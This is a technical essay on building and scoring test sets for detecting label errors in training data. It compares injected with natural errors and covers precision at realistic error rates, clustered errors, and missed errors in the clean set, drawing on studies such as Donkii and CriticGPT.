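If three clean labels have losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and three errors have losses of 2.1, 2.2 and 5.3, the gaps between them, taken in order, are 2, 2 and 5, and the distance is their average, 3. Errors are easy to find by their loss when this distance is large. In the results below, uniform errors replace labels at random, and class-based errors follow a table of which labels are confused with which.

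| Source of errors | Tweets | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 5.62 | 5.04 |
| Class-based | 5.23 | 4.91 |
| Dissenting label | 4.02 | – |
| Dissenting worker | 3.44 | – |
| Crowd majority | 2.33 | – |
| Real errors | – | 2.67 |

If the losses on clean labels were close to zero, the distance of 5.62 for random errors would correspond to a typical probability of about 0.4% for the wrong label, and the distance of 2.33 for human errors to about 10%. The losses on human errors also vary widely and overlap with those on clean data, as the losses on real errors do.

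No dataset in the table has both real errors and rejected labels, but the figures for random errors are similar in the two datasets, so a rough comparison of the columns is reasonable. The real errors come from film reviews that a detector had already marked as suspicious, and the detectors in this study tend to flag labels to which a model assigns low probability. Real errors with a low loss were therefore less likely to be sampled, so the true distance is probably smaller than 2.67, which strengthens the case against random errors.

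A more serious weakness is that a small distance doesn't prove the labels are wrong. If a researcher called correct labels errors, the losses on them would match those on the clean data, and the distance would be close to zero. Some of the crowd's majority labels may lie near the clean data because they are defensible and the experts followed a different convention. The test exposes unrealistic errors well, but someone has to read the remaining ones to confirm that they are errors.

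To collect real errors, Chong and colleagues had five crowdworkers label each review independently, which let them measure agreement, unlike the discussions used for Donkii. When they followed an earlier study's procedure, agreement was 0.13 on film reviews and 0.01 on Amazon product reviews, on a scale where 0 is the level expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. Workers spent an average of five seconds or less on each Amazon review. Without independent labels, Chong and colleagues might not have noticed how poor the labels were. They then added a qualifying test and hidden control questions, restricted who could take part and aimed to pay $10 an hour. Agreement rose to 0.46 on film reviews and 0.56 on Amazon reviews.

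Human errors also do more harm in training than random ones. Chong and colleagues put up to 20% errors into the tweet data. The model's accuracy on correctly labelled tweets stayed high with random errors but fell steadily with human errors, because the model learned the human errors. Replacing all the experts' labels with the crowd's majority labels changed a fifth of them. The model then appeared to be 89.3% accurate when tested on the crowd's labels, but was 82.0% accurate on the experts'.

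### Rejected drafts and reviewers' edits

The method needs at least two human labels per item, and instruction datasets rarely include two outputs for the same prompt with one known to be better. But projects routinely produce such material when reviewers correct writers' first drafts, send them back or discard them. If a project keeps these drafts, each of Chong and colleagues' methods has a counterpart for instruction data.

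To imitate a dissenting label, a program could replace a random finished output with the draft that a reviewer rejected. To imitate a dissenting worker, it could pick one writer and restore all of that writer's drafts that reviewers later corrected. In a converted dataset, this could mean restoring the first upload of every task by one contributor, whose templates would all contain the same misunderstanding. The counterpart of the crowd majority is an output that ordinary reviewers approved and an expert later found to be wrong. Such errors would probably be the hardest to detect and the most expensive to collect.

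The number of drafts that reviewers corrected limits the error rate. If reviewers made real corrections to 800 of 10,000 outputs, a researcher can build sets with any error rate up to 8%. SNI-Donkii and ADC-Donkii don't let researchers choose the error rate. Each draft should replace the finished output in the training data, so that the two don't both appear. The clean set can come from other outputs that the reviewers checked.

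Another advantage of reviewers' edits over ADC-Donkii's pairs is that the researcher can see exactly what the reviewer changed, because the draft and the final version answer the same prompt, often in nearly the same words.

A rejected draft does not necessarily contain an error, however. Reviewers also turn down drafts that are too long, too stiff or not quite what the client wanted, and most disagreement about open-ended outputs is of this kind. The reviewer's reason should therefore be collected along with the draft. A comment such as "The total is wrong" identifies an error and its category. If the comment is "Make it friendlier", the reviewer is expressing a preference, and the draft could serve as a clean instance with an unusual style.

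Datasets written by models could supply the same material more cheaply, because many developers generate several candidates and use a filter to choose among them. The rejected candidates contain natural errors. But the filter is itself an error detector, so a test set made of its rejects would favour similar detectors. People would have to read a sample of the rejected outputs to remove the good ones, and a sample of the accepted outputs to find the errors the filter missed.

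## Assembling the set and checking its labels

Someone who has collected or made a few hundred errors still has to decide how many good instances to include with them. This choice can change a detector's precision more than any improvement to the detector.

### The error rate

Suppose that a detector catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of good instances. The table shows what happens in 10,000 instances.

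| Error rate | Errors caught | Good instances flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 of 5,000 | 500 of 5,000 | 89% |
| 8% | 640 of 800 | 920 of 9,200 | 41% |
| 2% | 160 of 200 | 980 of 9,800 | 14% |
| 1% | 80 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 | 7% |

A balanced set flatters the detector because it contains so few good instances to flag by mistake. If $\pi$ is the error rate, $t$ the share of errors that the detector catches and $f$ the share of good instances that it flags, then

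$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) measured this effect in financial data. Its detector records each sudden move in the price of US stock-index futures as an economic announcement, and official calendars show which announcements were real. On Federal Reserve meeting dates, every candidate was real, so precision was 100%. On the first Fridays of the month, 82% of candidates were real and precision was 91%. On business days 6 to 16 of each month, only about 10% were real, and precision fell to 18%.

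Anyone applying the average from the Federal Reserve dates and first Fridays would have expected 95.5%. The formula gives 17.7%, but this uses a catch rate measured on the same days, which a user would not know in advance. With the average catch rate from the other two groups, it still gives about 20%. No one could measure the false-alarm rate on the Federal Reserve dates, because they included no false candidates.

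A balanced test set is still useful if its makers report $t$ and $f$, since readers can then calculate precision for the error rate they expect. This works only if the clean set resembles the good data that the detector will meet and is large enough to measure a small $f$. ADC-Donkii has 173 clean instances. If a detector catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags one clean instance, its precision at a 1% error rate would be about 58%. If it wrongly flags three, its precision would be about 32%, and the difference between one false alarm and three can easily be due to chance.

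For a scorer, the equivalent is to give every clean instance a weight when calculating average precision:

$$w = \frac{N_{\text{err}}}{N_{\text{clean}}} \times \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

A ranking of five instances whose only errors are first and fourth has an average precision of 0.75. For an error rate of 1%, each good instance gets a weight of 2/3 × 99 = 66, so the two good instances above the second error count as 132. Precision at that error is 2/134, or about 0.015, and average precision falls to 0.51. The scikit-learn function that Donkii uses accepts such weights.

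Another option is to fix the number of instances that people will check. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, let every detector flag as many instances as the dataset has errors. They then report the share of errors each detector misses. In a dataset with 200 errors, a detector that misses 30% of them flags 140 errors and 60 correct instances, so its precision and recall are both 70%.

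Klie and colleagues report precision and recall for the top 10% of each ranking. The error rate limits how high these figures can be. If half the instances are errors, recall cannot exceed 20%. If 1% are errors, precision cannot exceed 10%.

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) treats error detection as deciding what people should review first, but reports results at the threshold with the best F1 score. Finding that threshold requires data whose errors are already marked, so a user with new data will probably do worse.

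### Errors that share a task

SNI-Donkii has 585 errors, but they come from only 17 tasks. If a detector recognises one reversed label in a task, it will probably recognise most of the others, so 64 errors from that task are a much weaker test of the detector than 64 errors from different tasks.

*DiagnosticIQ* (2026) gives the standard correction. If there are $n$ errors, an average of $m$ per task, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a task, the effective sample size is

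$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is 585/17, or 34.4. With an assumed correlation of 0.5, the effective size is 585 / (1 + 33.4 × 0.5), or about 33.

| Correlation within a task | Effective number of errors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 585 |
| 0.1 | 135 |
| 0.5 | 33 |
| 0.9 | 19 |
| 1 | 17 |

If a detector catches half of the errors, 585 independent errors would give a 95% interval of about ±4 percentage points. With an effective size of 33, the interval is ±17 points. The effective size may be even smaller, because the formula uses the average task size, while some tasks in SNI-Donkii have 64 errors and others only one or two.

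Correlations in data of this kind can be well above 0.5. *DiagnosticIQ* is a benchmark with about 45 questions for each industrial maintenance rule. Across 30 models, the correlation between a model's results on questions from the same rule ranges from 0.87 to 0.91. The benchmark's thousands of questions therefore give only as much information as about 130 independent ones. Accounting for this widens the interval around a typical score from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points, which is too wide to separate the three best models.

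Grouping also affects thresholds. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) examines thresholds set on 25,028 partial solutions to 500 questions. Its formula gives an effective sample size of 812, while a simulation gives about 1,300.

#### Resampling by task

The bootstrap is a common way to calculate an interval. It draws many random samples from the test set and recalculates the score for each. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that drawing single items is wrong when items come in groups, because the method assumes the items are independent. In the paper's examples, correcting for groups makes the standard error up to three times larger.

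For SNI-Donkii, the program should draw 17 tasks at random, with replacement, and keep all the errors and clean instances in each. A task drawn twice counts twice, and on average about six of the 17 tasks will be missing from a draw. The program then calculates average precision on the draw, repeats the procedure several thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. To compare two detectors, it should calculate the difference between their scores on each draw.

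Seventeen tasks are few even for this method. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) warns that narrow intervals from five groups do not show that the effective sample is large. It also helps to leave out one task at a time, as *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) does with the 14 subjects of a language-model benchmark. If removing a single task changes which detector scores higher, the test set cannot show which is better.

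#### Scattered errors and whole-task errors

Two sets with the same error rate can test different abilities, depending on how the errors are distributed across tasks. For example, a set of 100 tasks with 64 instances each and an error rate of 8% contains 512 errors. These could be all the instances in eight tasks, or they could be spread across all 100 tasks, with about five in each.

As with emptied outputs, scattered errors are easier to detect, because the model can still learn the correct rule from the rest of the task. Klie and colleagues found a similar pattern in news text, where inconsistent labels made up about half of the errors that most detectors found, but about three quarters of those that few detectors found. They suggest that these labels were hard to detect because they were common.

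A detector can look for errors that affect a whole task by averaging its scores over each task, but this would hardly help if every task had five errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried averaging on SNI-Donkii, and the best average precision rose from 48.1% for instances to 69.3% for tasks. They do not give a random baseline for tasks. If they ranked the 17 faulty tasks against the 17 corrected versions, Bestgen's exact method gives a baseline of about 55%, compared with about 35% for instances. The detector would then beat chance by about 14 points on tasks and 13 on instances, so most of the improvement would come from the higher baseline.

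A good test set should contain both injected and natural errors, with a separate score for each. For whole-task errors, the number of tasks matters far more than the number of instances per task.

### The unlabelled set

SNI-Donkii contains 1,673 instances that count towards the score and 101,783 unlabelled instances that Donkii uses only for training. Checking the unlabelled instances at one minute each would take about 1,700 hours.

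Leaving the unchecked instances out of training as well would make the test less realistic. Someone who cleans a dataset trains on all of it, and the model learns what normal outputs look like mainly from those instances.

Leaving unlabelled instances out of the score hides most of the ranking that a user would see. A detector could rank 10,000 correct unlabelled instances above every known error and still get a perfect score.

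Difficult tasks could easily cause false alarms that the test does not count. In P3-Donkii and SNI-Donkii, all the clean instances come from the same tasks as the errors. Suppose a task in the unlabelled set asks for the ending of a story. Its outputs may contain no errors, but each ending is hard to predict, so its token probabilities are low. A user would find hundreds of these endings near the top of the list of suspected errors, but the test would not count them as false alarms because the task is unlabelled.

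Treating every unlabelled instance as good would be worse. If 2% of SNI-Donkii's unlabelled instances are errors, there are about 2,000 unmarked errors, compared with 585 marked ones. A perfect detector would flag both groups and appear to have a precision of 22%.

Pooling, a remedy from research on search engines, requires less work. Each detector ranks the full dataset, and people check the top 100 unlabelled instances from each ranking without knowing which detector chose them. Four detectors require at most 400 checks, and fewer if the lists overlap. The share of errors in each list shows how often a user checking that list would find an error.

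To estimate the error rate, the checkers should also read about 300 unlabelled instances drawn at random. Anyone who later tests a new detector has to check the 100 instances it ranks highest too, because these will include instances that nobody has read.

### Errors hidden in the clean set

If a detector flags a real error in the clean set, the flag is counted as a false positive. This is likely in ADC-Donkii because Donkii compared instances in pairs, so an instance could enter the clean set because its partner was worse.

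*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) reports many such errors in an existing dataset of news summaries. Earlier annotators had marked statements that the source article did not support. The researchers asked GPT-4o to list as many further errors as possible, even doubtful ones, and then judged each suggestion themselves. The number of marked errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131.

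Of the 500 summaries that the earlier annotators had considered free of errors, 128 contained at least one. The researchers dropped 181 examples whose labels they could not decide. In one, the summary said that an astronaut "left" the space station, while the article said only that it was time for him to leave. The published totals imply that 88 of the dropped examples came from those 500 summaries, which leaves 284 in the clean set.

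With the original labels, a perfect detector would have had a false-alarm rate of 26%. Its expected average precision on a balanced set would have been at most about 0.80.

Missed errors do more damage at realistic error rates, because the clean set is then much larger than the error set. Suppose a set has 100 marked errors and 9,900 instances marked clean, and annotators missed errors in 1% of the clean instances. A perfect detector finds the 100 marked errors and the 99 missed ones, so its precision appears to be about 50%. Weighting a small clean set to imitate a low error rate causes the same problem, since one missed error can then count as 99 false alarms.

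A test set made by injecting errors can still have wrong labels, because errors already in the data are counted as correct. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Hard Samples, Bad Labels*, change between 10% and 40% of the labels in standard image datasets and assume that the existing errors are negligible, though they describe error rates of at least 5% as typical of established benchmarks. If 5% of the unchanged labels were wrong, a perfect detector would have an apparent precision of 93% when 40% of the labels are changed, but only 69% when 10% are.

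#### Letting a model suggest and people decide

Peisakhovsky and colleagues' procedure suits instruction data well because a model can read every clean instance and people only have to judge its suggestions. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) describes a similar division of work for datasets that pair questions with database queries. A model writes a report on each example, and database experts review the reported problems and assign the final label.

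The main risk is that errors the model cannot detect stay in the clean set. Peisakhovsky and colleagues used GPT-4o to suggest errors, but they also tested it alongside three other models and used it to match the models' answers to the marked errors. This could favour GPT-4o, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best result. It is safer to use a model that will not take part in the test.

Two annotators independently judged the suggestions for 150 examples and agreed in 88% of cases, which shows that people can judge suggested errors fairly consistently. The agreement rate does not measure how many errors GPT-4o failed to suggest, and Peisakhovsky and colleagues acknowledge that some errors may remain.

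Two models can help estimate that number. Suppose that people confirm 60 errors suggested by model A and 50 suggested by model B, and that 30 of these are the same. Model B found half of A's errors, so its 50 are probably about half of all the errors, for a total of about 100. The two models found 80 different errors between them, leaving about 20 that neither found. The true number is probably higher, because models tend to miss the same errors. People should therefore also read some clean instances without seeing any suggestions.

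### Trivial detectors and construction faults

Before testing any real detector, the builder should try a few that cannot understand the data. Each injection rule leaves its own traces, and a rewriting control helps with those of a language model, but these checks work on any test set:

| Trivial detector | How it ranks instances | What to do if it scores well |
|---|---|---|
| Empty field | Those with an empty prompt or output come first | Report a separate score without them |
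| Length | Shortest first, then in a second run longest first | Match the lengths of errors and clean instances |
| Style classifier | A simple model learns from word and punctuation counts, then ranks tasks it has not seen | Read the features it relies on and add clean instances that share them |
| Hidden prompt | The detector receives only the output | Check how errors that depend on the prompt became visible without it |

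A simple search should find errors such as a missing space or a leftover "No input required", so a good score on them doesn't mean the test set is faulty. A good score is a concern when it comes from a feature that merely accompanies the errors. For example, a detector that finds swapped outputs without seeing the prompts must be using something other than the error.

Text length can distort test results in ways that a single score does not show. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested programs that try to recognise machine-written text, setting each program's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary human documents. One program, RADAR, caught 24% of machine texts at their original length and 74% when the researchers cut the texts to 50 words. But it also flagged 61% of human texts cut to 50 words, which Shill and Nandi could see because they shortened both kinds of text.

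They also note that some machine texts in DetectRL, one of their two data sources, open with a chat-style introduction, while none of the human texts do. A style classifier would quickly detect these openings.

Trivial detectors miss some faults. Shill and Nandi found that 336 of the 1,008 records labelled as human in one of DetectRL's ready-made test sets contained machine text, as did 10,847 of 32,574 in the matching training set. Both are almost exactly a third, which suggests a systematic mistake rather than careless annotation. The researchers matched the records to the original collection, where the labels were right, and concluded that the fault arose when DetectRL's makers built the sets. On this test set, a perfect detector would have appeared to misclassify a third of the human records as machine text.

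The same comparison works for error detection. A program can check that every clean instance is identical to its source and that every injected error differs from its source. Shill and Nandi repeat their check whenever they draw a sample, and their program rejects any sample that fails.

### A checklist in order

1. Choose how many errors to scatter and how many whole tasks to fill. Add tasks before adding instances to existing ones.
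2. Record the source, task and type of every error.
3. Match every instance to its source, remove duplicates and count each set again from the finished files.
4. Run the trivial detectors, repair the set and run them again.
5. Have a model that will not take part in the test suggest errors in the clean set, and let people decide. Drop the unclear cases and publish their number.
6. Read 300 random unlabelled instances to estimate the error rate.
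7. Keep some tasks aside for choosing thresholds, then fix the labels before testing any real detector.
8. Run the detectors on the full dataset and check the top 100 unlabelled instances from each.
9. Report the catch rate, the false-alarm rate and precision at several realistic error rates, with intervals from resampling by task. Print the best trivial detector's score beside them.

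## What detectors score on injected and on natural errors

Detectors usually score higher on injected errors than on natural ones. But in most published comparisons, the two test sets also differ in other ways, some of which could produce the gap by themselves.

### Eighteen detectors on nine labelled datasets

Klie and colleagues made the largest comparison. The table shows the highest average precision any scorer reached on each of their nine datasets. A random ranking would have an average precision about equal to the dataset's error rate.

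| Dataset | What the labels describe | Source of errors | Error rate | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS | Purpose of a travel request | Random | 4.8% | 0.98 |
| GUM | Parts of speech | Random | 5.0% | 0.98 |
| SST | Sentiment of film review sentences | Random | 4.9% | 0.50 |
| Companies | Details in short texts | Correction | 23.8% | 0.70 |
| Forex | Details in short texts | Correction | 7.8% | 0.70 |
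| Flights | Details in short texts | Correction | 4.1% | 0.68 |
| Tweets | Parts of speech | Disagreement | 11.8% | 0.42 |
| IMDb | Sentiment of film reviews | Correction | 2.0% | 0.35 |
| CoNLL-2003 | Names in news reports | Correction | 4.8% | 0.19 |

Four scorers exceed 0.9 on ATIS, while none exceeds 0.35 on IMDb. Klie and colleagues attribute the high scores on ATIS to its artificial errors. This fits Chong and colleagues' finding that models have higher losses on random errors than on human ones.

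The origin of the errors does not fully explain the scores in the table. The best score on Flights, which has natural errors, is 0.68, where chance is about 0.04. The best score on SST, which has random errors, is only 0.50. One likely reason is the number of labels. ATIS has 22, so a random replacement is often obviously wrong. SST has only two, and many sentences in film reviews are hard to classify. If a model misjudges 10% of the correctly labelled sentences in SST, its false alarms outnumber the errors by almost two to one.

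SST and IMDb are the fairest pair to compare because both cover film-review sentiment. Label Aggregation, a flagger that combines repeated predictions from one model, has an F1 of 0.35 on SST and 0.33 on IMDb. Errors are less than half as common in IMDb, which should lower F1 considerably. For example, if the flagger caught 80% of SST's errors, the same catch and false-alarm rates would give an F1 of only 0.18 at IMDb's error rate. By this measure, IMDb's natural errors are easier to flag than SST's random ones. This is probably partly because the crowdworkers who confirmed IMDb's errors saw only reviews that another detector had flagged. IMDb's reviews also give a model more evidence because they are longer than SST's single sentences.

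### Donkii's results

Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested their four scores with four models from Google's T5 family of language models, ranging from 60 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained for ten epochs and repeated the experiments with three random seeds. Average probability gave the best result on all three parts of the benchmark. The table shows its average precision in percent.

| Part | Errors | Chance | Small | Base | Large | XL |
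|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3-Donkii | Injected | 50.0 | **84.3** | 81.7 | 77.4 | 66.0 |
| SNI-Donkii | Natural | 34.9 | 30.3 | 42.4 | **48.1** | 38.9 |
| ADC-Donkii | Natural | 45.1 | **55.4** | 51.9 | 48.9 | 53.1 |

The best result beats chance by 34 percentage points on injected errors, and by 13 and 10 points on the two test sets of natural errors. These gains are somewhat optimistic, because each comes from the best of 16 combinations of score and model size, chosen on the same data used to measure the gain. On SNI-Donkii, 13 of the 16 combinations score below chance, meaning they tend to rank corrected instances as more suspect than faulty ones.

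The best model size also varies by dataset. The smallest model does best on P3-Donkii and ADC-Donkii, but worse than a random ranking on SNI-Donkii. On P3-Donkii, the score falls steadily with model size, perhaps because larger models memorise the damaged instances sooner. Weber-Genzel and colleagues recommend starting with the base size on new data, mainly for efficiency.

Averaging over epochs helps a little. Using only the last epoch lowered the best scores by 1.2 to 3.9 points. For whole tasks in SNI-Donkii, perplexity gave the best score, 69.3% against an estimated chance level of 55%. Taking the median over a task's instances generally worked better than taking the mean.

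Two of the four scores do little better than chance on the injected errors. Minimum probability stays within about 1.3 points of chance on P3-Donkii for every model except the largest, and the area under the margin never beats chance by more than 3.6 points. The minimum probability result fits the earlier calculation that this score cannot separate an emptied output from its clean copy. With three of the four model sizes, minimum probability beats chance by more on ADC-Donkii's natural errors than on the injected ones, so even within Donkii, injected errors are clearly easier for only some detectors.

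#### Scores by type of error

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report average probability for each category, using the best model size for each part. Because some categories are small, the table gives chance-level scores calculated with Bestgen's exact method, using the number of clean instances inferred from the published baselines.

| Part | Category | Errors | Chance | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
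| P3 | Damaged outputs | 9,777 | 50 | 89.4 | 39 |
| P3 | Truncated prompts | 2,460 | 50 | 68.0 | 18 |
| SNI | Incorrect output | 516 | 39 | 51.7 | 13 |
| SNI | Formatting | 64 | 52 | 51.9 | 0 |
| SNI | Model-modality mismatch | 3 | 6 | 14.9 | 9 |
| SNI | Noise | 2 | 9 | 30.6 | 22 |
| ADC | Noise | 77 | 50 | 49.8 | 0 |
| ADC | Model-modality mismatch | 29 | 54 | 61.5 | 7 |
| ADC | Facts and mathematics | 14 | 35 | 55.7 | 21 |
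| ADC | Incorrect output | 13 | 43 | 62.6 | 20 |
| ADC | Underspecified input | 13 | 54 | 72.2 | 18 |

The published table has no count for incorrect outputs in SNI-Donkii, and 516 is what remains after subtracting the other categories.

Donkii simulates underspecified input by truncating prompts, and average probability beats chance by 18 points on both the truncated prompts and the naturally underspecified inputs. If injected errors were easier to detect in general, the gain should have been larger on the truncated prompts. This is only a hint, because a score from 13 errors can easily be off by 15 or 20 points. The published standard deviations are much smaller, but they measure variation between training runs, not between samples of errors.

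The overall score on ADC-Donkii is low in large part because noise makes up more than half of the dataset's errors, and average probability ranks noise no better than chance. Other combinations did better on the two categories with no gain, with the best beating the published baseline by 18 points on noise and 14 on formatting.

### Other explanations for Donkii's gap

Weber-Genzel and colleagues say that the larger gain on P3-Donkii is probably due to injected errors being generally easier to detect, and they cite Klie and colleagues. The three parts also differ in many other respects:

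| | P3-Donkii | SNI-Donkii | ADC-Donkii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the data | Converted | Converted | Model-written |
| Average prompt | 118 words | 165 words | 15 words |
| Average output | 9 words | 6 words | 44 words |
| Errors among scored instances | 50% | 35% | 46% |
| Marked errors | 12,237 | 585 | 146 |
| Instances in total | 423,946 | 103,456 | 48,744 |

The error rate explains little of the difference in scores between the datasets. The best scorer covers 69% of the distance from chance to a perfect score on P3-Donkii, but only about 20% on the other two datasets. Output length may matter more for ADC-Donkii, because one wrong token barely changes an average over 44 words.

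P3-Donkii and SNI-Donkii are more alike, since both are converted datasets with short outputs. But three of P3-Donkii's four rules damage only a random half of a task, while many of SNI-Donkii's errors are consistent throughout a task. Such errors would probably be hard to detect even if someone had injected them.

The emptied outputs, which one line of code can find, also raise the score on P3-Donkii.

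#### An experiment that would separate the causes

SNI-Donkii already contains most of what a fair comparison needs, because the corrected version of each faulty instance is available. Researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Build a natural version of the training data with the 585 faulty instances in place.
2. Build an injected version by replacing each faulty instance with its correction and then damaging that correction by a fixed rule. Both versions then have the same prompts, tasks, number of errors and clean instances, except where a rule has to damage the prompt.
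3. Match the kind of fault where possible. For example, a wrong answer in one version should correspond to a wrong answer in the other, not to an empty output.
4. Train the same models on both versions with the same seeds and compare the detectors' scores, resampling whole tasks to get an interval for the difference.
5. Repeat the comparison with half of the errors in each task corrected. If the gap between natural and injected errors shrinks, the consistency of the natural errors was part of the cause.

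With 17 tasks, this experiment could detect only a large difference. A project that keeps its reviewers' rejected drafts could repeat it with many more tasks.

### Matched comparisons on code

*RTLReviewBench* (2026) uses this kind of study design for code that describes computer hardware. Twelve language models reviewed the same 42 hardware designs, once with a real bug that a language model had made while writing the code and once with a bug that a program had injected by changing a single operator. The reviewers missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the injected bug in 9 of 504, and ten of the twelve models found the injected bugs easier. Because the hardware designs and their correct versions were the same for both kinds of bug, this is good evidence that a bug's origin affects how easy it is to detect. Injected bugs may be easier because a changed operator stands out, while a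 real bug sits in code written to look right.

The effect is small in practice, however. The models caught 94% of the real bugs and 98% of the injected ones, but they also rejected more than a fifth of the correct designs. If 5% of designs had bugs, about 18% of the rejected designs would be faulty when the bugs were real, and 20% when they were injected. False alarms therefore matter more than this difference when choosing a reviewer.

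*RTLReviewBench* also shows how wrong labels can make natural errors look hard to detect. Most models at first seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one code-writing model. All of these misses came from three faulty test items, and nine of the twelve models caught every bug in the remaining items from that source.

*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) found a much larger gap. It studies a system that withholds a model's answer to a database question if the answer looks unreliable. The researchers planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each. Fixed checks caught every planted error of the kinds they covered. For the kinds checked by a language model, the system withheld 70% to 90% of the altered answers. But it withheld only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. It also withheld between a third and two fifths of the unchanged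 correct answers, so it hardly distinguished the model's own errors from correct answers.

This comparison is less well matched because the injected errors are in answers to questions the model had solved, while the natural errors are in answers to questions it got wrong, which are likely to be harder. The same problem affects any test set built by injecting errors only into instances that were easy to verify as correct.

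### When inserted errors are harder

People can deliberately make injected errors hard to detect. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to review code. OpenAI's contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and checked each bug against an existing critic. They were supposed to keep a bug only if the critic missed it in at least one of three attempts, though OpenAI did not enforce this strictly.

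The natural bugs came from answers that an earlier reviewer had rated poorly, with a clear explanation of the fault. On average, the inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to catch. McAleese and colleagues explain that somebody had already caught every natural bug once. Test sets that rely on corrections are likewise biased toward errors that people can catch.

The adversarial method also has a weakness, because it measures a bug's difficulty relative to the critic that the contractors used. Another critic may easily catch a bug that this one misses. OpenAI updated the contractors' critic twice while collecting the data.

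### Whether the order of detectors changes

A test set with injected errors would still be useful if it ranked detectors correctly. Published results suggest that it can separate good detectors from poor ones but ranks the good ones less reliably.

In the text classification results of Klie and colleagues, the same five of nine scorers lead on ATIS, SST and IMDb, but in different orders. Data Map Confidence, the method of Swayamdipta and colleagues, ties for first on ATIS and comes second on SST and fifth on IMDb. It is also second of nine on GUM, with 0.95, and fifth on the tweets, with 0.27. It never comes first on a natural set. Donkii's average probability adapts the same idea to longer outputs, so random errors may inflate the scores of this whole family of detectors.

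The ranking of detectors can also change because natural sets contain kinds of error that random replacement does not produce. Label Entropy flags words that carry different labels in different places. It scores 0.60 on GUM's random errors, where the leaders score 0.98. On CoNLL-2003, where many errors are inconsistencies, it has the highest score, though only 0.19. Among the CoNLL-2003 errors of medium difficulty, Label Entropy found 63% of the inconsistencies and none of the plain mistakes. Classification Uncertainty, which uses the probability of the given label, found 36% of the inconsistencies and 94% of the plain mistakes. A test set without inconsistencies would not show the benefit of using both.

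Donkii's 16 combinations of score and model size also allow a comparison by rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated.

| Parts compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| P3 (injected) and ADC (natural) | 0.74 |
| P3 (injected) and SNI (natural) | 0.34 |
| SNI (natural) and ADC (natural) | −0.05 |

Detectors' scores on the two natural parts agree with each other less than either set agrees with the scores on the injected part, so a natural test set does not necessarily predict which detector will work on another natural dataset. The best combination on P3-Donkii is also the best on ADC-Donkii, but it does worse than chance on SNI-Donkii.

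A detector trained on injected errors can have an advantage on tests that use injected errors. CriticGPT's training data consisted mostly of inserted bugs. Before OpenAI added a search procedure that produces longer reviews, CriticGPT missed inserted bugs much less often than ChatGPT, but its reviews of natural bugs could be less complete than ChatGPT's. McAleese and colleagues report that it had learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, a weakness that a test on inserted bugs alone would not have revealed.

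Other studies found that detectors rank in the same order on injected and natural errors, but they compared few detectors or very unequal ones. Liu and colleagues found the same order for three detectors on generated and real errors in tables. *DataTrace* (2026), which asks models to find the cause of faults in data processing, reports the same order for GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 on injected faults and on ten real incidents. These models differ so much in ability that almost any reasonable test would rank them correctly. In a later round with 40 real incidents and three newer models, the models' scores differed more on the real incidents than on the injected faults. One of these models, a version of GPT-5.6, was right on 38 of the 39 incidents it completed.

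Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, built clean, injected and natural sets from the same 484 optimisation problems, such as planning deliveries at the lowest cost. Their detector, which divides the checking among several specialised language-model agents, beat a single agent on both kinds of error. On injected errors, its first diagnosis named the right broad category in 77% of cases, against 72% for the single agent. On natural errors, its F1 was 0.62, against 0.52. Because the measures differ, these figures do not show which kind of error was harder to detect. Li and colleagues could have made that comparison by also reporting F1 on the injected and clean sets together.

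### Newer detectors on natural errors

The results of Klie and colleagues date from 2022 and those on Donkii from 2023 and 2024. Both come from models that are tiny by current standards, so we can infer little from them about what a strong language model could find by reading each instance. Nobody seems to have published a test of that on Donkii.

McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that one annotator had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer alongside the criticism. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second annotator re-rated "flawless" answers without seeing a criticism, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. CriticGPT therefore found natural errors in instruction data at several times the background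 rate, although the criticism may have persuaded some of the contractors.

The most thorough recent tests use text-to-SQL data, in which each question comes with a query in the database language SQL. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, searched for wrong queries in BIRD, a widely used benchmark. Their system works in four steps:

1. Four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, each write a query for the question.
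2. A program runs the queries and compares their results and structure with those of the recorded query. In total, 44 simple rules vote on whether the recorded query is right, or abstain.
3. A statistical model estimates how reliable each rule is from how the rules agree, without any human labels. It then selects the 500 clearest cases as training data.
4. From these cases, SALUS learns which language model to trust for which kind of query, and combines their verdicts.

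On 298 hand-checked examples, SALUS has an F1 of 0.92. A simple majority vote of the four models reaches 0.89, so most of the performance comes from the models. On a random sample of 200 examples, SALUS scores 0.86 and the majority vote scores 0.78. The five methods that Zhou and colleagues compare in the main results rank in the same order on both sets.

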